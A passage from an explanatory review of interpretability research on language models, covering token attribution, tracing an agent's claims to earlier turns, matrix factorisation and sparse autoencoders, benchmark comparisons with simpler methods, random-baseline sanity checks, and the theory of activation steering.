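All the methods except CFKD need labels showing which training pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested those four twice, with the true labels and with labels from SpRAy, the clustering method that had found the source tags on the horse photographs. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and with groups of very few pictures. Few validation pictures had the shortcut without its usual label, or the label without the shortcut, so it was also hard to tell which corrected network was best. For shortcuts subtler than a source tag, someone may have to label the pictures by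 hand, which is often impractical.

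## Language models: from highlighted words to learned features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the case against scoring individual pixels also applies to scoring individual tokens. In the review "The film was not bad at all", the words "not" and "bad" express praise only in combination.

Suppose that a classifier's logit for "positive" changes like this when someone hides one or both of those words:

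| Visible words | Logit |
| --- | --- |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 |
| "not" only | 0 |
| "bad" only | −2 |
| Neither | 0 |

SHAP averages each word's effect over the two orders in which the words could be revealed. Revealing "not" changes the logit by 0 if "bad" is still hidden and by 3 if it is visible, so "not" scores 1.5. "Bad" scores −0.5, the average of −2 and 1. The heat map would colour "not" red and "bad" blue, as if "not" were positive by itself. It leaves out the interaction between the words. Their separate effects on the logit, 0 and −2, add up to −2, but together they change it by 1. The difference of 3 comes from the combination.

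Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give a similar example, "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score words one at a time gave positive scores to "never" and "fails". SPEX scores combinations of words instead. It treats the model's output as a sum with one term for every possible combination, most of them close to zero, and looks for the few large ones. A text of *n* words has 2ⁿ combinations, far too many to try. SPEX therefore chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, and works out which combinations matter from the changes in output. On long inputs, it predicted the model's output for partly hidden texts up to 20 per cent better than single-word methods. It works for inputs of about 1,000 words but takes tens of thousands of runs of the model. A later version, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs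 about a tenth as many.

Scoring pairs of words can address the complaint about single words without using the hidden layers, just as wavelets improved on pixels while still describing the image. A pair score shows that "not" and "bad" jointly affect the output, but it applies to only one sentence and doesn't show how the model represents the combination. If the model represents mild praise as a direction in a hidden layer, the same direction could appear in "not bad at all", "never fails" and many other phrases.

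### Attention weights and token scores

A language model's attention heads calculate, for each token, how much weight to give the other tokens in view. Anyone can display these weights as a heat map, but researchers have disagreed about whether they explain the model's predictions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based scores and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that the conclusion depended on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test had to consider the whole trained model instead of swapping the weights alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, compares the dispute with the earlier one over saliency maps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions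 with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) takes a middle position, describing raw attention as easy to compute but not always faithful.

Most other token methods are adapted from image methods. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares several. Gradient times input uses the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, instead of pixels. Occlusion hides tokens instead of parts of a picture, and ReAGent replaces them with plausible alternatives. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and each new token has its own set of scores.

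The tests again involve deleting the most important parts of the input or keeping only those parts. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) deletes a token by replacing its embedding with zeros. An embedding of zeros doesn't correspond to any word, so this method has the same weakness as blacking out pixels. Swapping in real words avoids that problem, but the score then depends on which words are used. For example, replacing "bad" in "not bad" with "good" produces a very different phrase from replacing it with "long".

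### Tracing a claim to its source

Token attribution works best when the user wants to know where in a text something came from. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, study this for AI agents, which may look up and summarise records many turns before they answer. In one of their conversations, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. An ordinary attribution method, applied once to the whole conversation, gave its highest score to the previous turn, a message that confirmed the cancellation and didn't mention insurance. The claim depended on the customer's health reason for cancelling, given five turns earlier, and on an insurance field in a booking record from much further back.

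The method missed these sources because the agent had already combined them in an intermediate message. Tang and colleagues therefore apply attribution repeatedly. They score every earlier sentence, give each turn the score of its strongest sentence, and keep the top three turns. If one of these turns is the agent's own message, they explain that message in the same way. If it is the result of a lookup, they go to the message that requested the lookup and continue from there. A branch ends at a user's message, at the system's instructions, or after eight steps.

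They tested this on 3,970 passages from 685 conversations. Attribution methods found 11 to 38 per cent of the original sources when applied once, depending on the model, and 82 to 94 per cent when applied repeatedly. Language models wrote the reference answers, but three of the researchers reviewed 100 of them, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed most. Moderate errors in the references would probably not reverse such a large improvement.

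The traces don't necessarily describe the computation of the model that wrote the answer. In one of the two collections of conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages, and a different, open model supplied the attributions. Such a trace shows which earlier turns contain the information behind a claim. That is usually what someone checking a refund needs, since they can open the booking record and read it. A hidden feature labelled "insurance" would help little here, because the source is already in words.

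### Factorising the activations of an MLP

For questions about what the model has represented, Shafran and colleagues return to matrix factorisation, with tokens in place of the positions in the Labrador photograph. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, has attention heads that move information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately. The MLP contains thousands of hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron *i* has an activation *a*ᵢ and a fixed output vector **v**ᵢ, and the MLP adds the following to the token's representation:

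*a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + *a*₃**v**₃ + …

The table to be factorised, *A*, has one row per neuron and one column per token, and each entry is a neuron's activation at that token. As with the Labrador, the product of two smaller tables approximates it:

*A* ≈ *ZY*

Each column of *Z* is a feature, a weighted combination of neurons. Each row of *Y* gives the strength of one feature at every token. Because the neurons of many language models can have negative activations, the researchers use semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in *Z* but not in *Y*. For example, if two neurons have activations (2, −1), (4, −2) and (0, 3) at three tokens, the features (2, −1) and (0, 3), with strengths (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), reproduce them exactly. Ordinary NMF could not produce the −1 or the −2. Features still can't cancel one another by having negative strengths, the property Shafran and colleagues value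 in NMF. They also keep only the largest 1 per cent of the weights in each feature (5 per cent for the small model GPT-2), so that each feature involves only a limited group of neurons.

The dataset had only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. The same model labeled each feature based on the passages where *Y* showed it to be strongest. One feature in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B was strongest on forms of the word "resonate", and one in layer 23 was strongest on passages about historical documentation. For steering in later layers, where a feature's effect on the output describes it better, GPT-4o-mini instead based the labels on the tokens that each feature makes most and least likely.

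Shafran and colleagues tested detection by having a language model write five sentences that fit a feature's label and five neutral ones. For each sentence they took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations, averaged these for the two groups, and computed

detection score = log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

More than three quarters of the features scored above zero, but this is an easy threshold to pass, since averages of 0.22 and 0.20 would be enough. The scores were about as good as those of publicly available sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and better than those of SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. The second comparison is weak evidence because SAEs usually need far more data and these were hard to train.

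To test steering, the researchers gave the model the words "I think that", strengthened a feature while the model continued the text, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the result for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. They tried seven strengths in both directions and kept the best result for each feature. Semi-NMF did better than the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat directions computed as a difference of averages, although those used labelled examples. Keeping only the best result raised every method's scores, so the ranking may be more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The experiments used at most 400 features, so nobody yet knows whether Semi-NMF would keep its lead at a realistic scale.

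A smaller experiment on the days of the week gives better evidence that the features correspond to mechanisms in the model. The features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. When Shafran and colleagues amplified the core in GPT-2 Large, the logits of all seven days rose by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying only Wednesday's own neurons raised the logit of "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered that of every other day by at least 2.7. The effects weren't always limited to one day, as Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" slightly and Saturday's raised "Sunday". Still, the factorisation predicted which neurons to change and roughly what would happen, even though nobody had specified that weekdays form a group.

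### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are the most common way to find features in language models. They are based on the hypothesis of superposition, that a layer represents more features than it has units. This is possible if features are directions in the layer's space and only a few are active at a time. An activation vector **x** would then be a sum of a few directions from a very large set, which the SAE is trained to find.

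An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature. The second, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get an approximation **x̂** of the original vector:

**z** = ReLU(*W*ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ)

**x̂** = *W*_d**z** + **b**_d

The columns of *W*_d are the feature directions, and **b**ₑ and **b**_d are constants that the SAE also learns. Training changes all of these to reduce

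loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first part penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises strength, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Suppose a layer has two units, the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and **x** is (3, 4). The first two directions with strengths 3 and 4 reproduce **x** exactly, and so does the third alone with a strength of 5. If *λ* is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single-feature description. It also favours slightly understating the feature's strength, because reducing it to 4.95 makes the reconstruction a little less accurate but lowers the loss to 0.4975. Many newer SAEs avoid this understatement by limiting or penalising the number of active features instead of their total strength.

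The sets of features can be very large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, 32 times the number of dimensions in the layer. That is too many to label by hand, so another language model usually reads the passages that activate each feature most and writes a label.

AI developers have built SAEs for their own models. Google published Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes work Anthropic first released in 2024, applies SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet.

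### SAEs against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with much simpler methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so the SAE had a feature for each one, at least according to the labels.

For detection, each method had to tell passages that contain a concept from passages that don't, some of which use a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it. For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

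| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |
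| Gradient times input | 0.246 | not tested |

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations. ReFT-r1, a method by Wu and colleagues, learns a single direction for both detecting a concept and steering a model toward it. Prompting means either asking a language model whether the concept is present or telling the steered model to include it.

SAE features did poorly on both tasks. In detection, much of the problem was the features' labels, since using labelled examples to choose a different feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Even then, the SAE just matched a classifier that only counted words. That classifier's strong result also suggests that the test was fairly easy, with many concepts recognisable from vocabulary. Gradient times input and integrated gradients scored worse than guessing, but Wu and colleagues used them to find a concept in a passage, which isn't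 what people normally use heat maps for.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with topic tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For example, a feature got the label "baseball" if it was active mostly in posts tagged "baseball" and in most of those posts. They kept the 50 best matches for each website and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several websites, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, had done in AxBench, but prompting still worked better.

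The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested whether the SAE could steer towards each one. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that best matched a tag, so they showed that some SAE features steer the model well, but not that every concept a user might choose has such a feature. Simple tags such as "baseball" are also easier to steer towards than many automatic labels, and prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products. They regard it as a controlled way of damaging the model that is more useful for checking whether a feature's label is right.

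### Random models and random directions

Adebayo and colleagues had asked whether heat maps change when a network's weights are randomised. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature.

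In many settings, especially for the larger models, the features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained models. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to only one word, which is very easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues destroyed these patterns by giving every occurrence of a token a different random embedding, the scores fell almost to chance.

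The trained and random models differed in a way the standard scores didn't measure. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. A high interpretability score therefore shows that people or machines can describe a feature, but it is weak evidence of whether the model had to learn anything to produce it.

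Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one baseline they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained the rest, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on all the usual measures:

| Measure | Baseline | Trained SAE |
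| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline, "soft-frozen", is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, and a unit vector turned that far has a component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. But if an SAE can score this well while its directions stay near arbitrary starting points, the scores are poor evidence that trained SAEs have found the directions the model uses.

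They tested that with artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each vector had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as features in real models are, all four types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none. So an SAE can find the true directions, and its type matters a great deal, but you can't tell from the quality of the reconstruction whether it has found them. For someone looking for a rare shortcut, the loss of the uncommon directions is the most worrying result.

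### Detecting, steering and explaining

The difference of averages, which did so well at detection, is a concept activation vector. Wu and colleagues compute it from texts with and without a concept, just as the CAV (0.6, 0.8) came from striped and random pictures. *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) treats such differences and SAE directions as interchangeable forms of concept vector. A person chooses the concept before computing a difference of averages, but has to name the concept for an SAE direction after the SAE has learned it.

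What researchers do with the vector varies more. Suppose a token's activations **h** are (4, 5), the concept's direction **v** is (0.6, 0.8), and the logit *S* for some answer is *h*₁ − *h*₂, so its gradient is (1, −1):

| Question | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the concept present? | **h** · **v** | 6.4 |
| Would more of it raise the logit? | **v** · ∇*S* | −0.2 |
| What happens if we add more? | *S*(**h** + 2**v**) − *S*(**h**) | −0.4 |
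| How much did it contribute to this logit? | (**h** · **v**)(**v** · ∇*S*) | −1.28 |

The first row shows detection, the second shows the sensitivity that TCAV counts, and the third shows steering. Only the last row explains the answer the model gave. In this example, the concept is strongly present but counts against the answer. In a nonlinear network, the last figure would be an estimate, subject to the usual doubts about gradients and baselines. AxBench tested detection and steering, and a method could do well at both without showing why a model gave a particular answer.

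Barez and colleagues discuss monitoring, steering and editing as ways to use internal features for safety. Monitoring only needs a feature that responds whenever it should, whereas steering and editing need one that can be used to control the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear whether current methods are good enough to catch the serious failures that tests of behaviour miss.

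An experiment by Su and colleagues shows that researchers can control a model's output without explaining it. For a given concept vector, they look for the attention heads whose outputs point most nearly in the same direction. Five heads in Gemma 2 2B matched an SAE feature for "French". When the sign of their outputs was reversed, the share of 3,188 French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85.4 to 1.7 per cent. Steering with the SAE feature itself reduced the share to 4.0 per cent at best. The five heads clearly matter for answering in French. The results for "San Francisco" were less clear. After the same change to the heads matched to that concept, the model included New York City and London in a list of five cities in California. Su and colleagues suspect that the feature covered more than San Francisco. The change certainly affected more than one city's name, so it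 can't show what part the concept of San Francisco played in the original list.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, ask why a direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that put it into words, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small step along **v**, this probability changes by approximately

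σ(*J***v**) × σ(**r**) × corr(**r**, *J***v**)

Here *J***v** is the change that the step causes in the logits of all tokens, and **r** is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the step changes the output, whatever the change is. Shafran and Geva measured it in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the output is sensitive to very few directions. The effective number of these directions was typically 23 to 47, about 1 per cent of the layer's dimensions. A probe can detect a concept along some other direction, but moving the activations that way will barely change the output.

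Responsiveness, the second factor, depends on the context, not the direction. It equals √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the total probability of the concept's tokens. This is 0.5 when *q* is a half, about 0.1 when *q* is 1 per cent and 0.01 when *q* is 0.01 per cent, so steering works best when the concept is already reasonably likely. In the experiments, as long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to tokens that had been among the most likely 2.5 per cent before steering.

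The last factor, alignment, is the extent to which the step favours the concept's tokens over others. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for the same concept in different contexts and found that these directions had little in common, with a cosine similarity below 0.2 in most of the models even in late layers. One of their prompts reads "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". When the aim is to make "green" more likely as the next word, adding the direction for green at the word "green" has 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the end of the prompt, seven tokens later. The output is most sensitive to changes at the end, but the alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word.

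Across 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of ordinary text, steering with a difference of averages lost 84 per cent of its effect when capacity was low and 95 per cent when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely. These results were partly inevitable, because the three factors multiply to give the effect of a small step. But in the experiment the formula also remained a good guide for steps of practical size. The experiment covers only concepts that show up in particular words, and a concept such as "the user is mistaken" might change an answer without being tied to any particular words.

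These results also matter for TCAV, which uses one direction for a whole class. If the best direction changes this much with the context, a concept may score near 0.5 because it makes the class much more likely for some inputs and much less likely for others.

Shafran and Geva used the first factor to improve linear probes, restricting each probe to the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive for that concept. The median steering score rose by 17 per cent for Llama and 118 per cent for Gemma, with the other two models in between. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The improved probes often steered about as well as a plain difference of averages, which requires no training.
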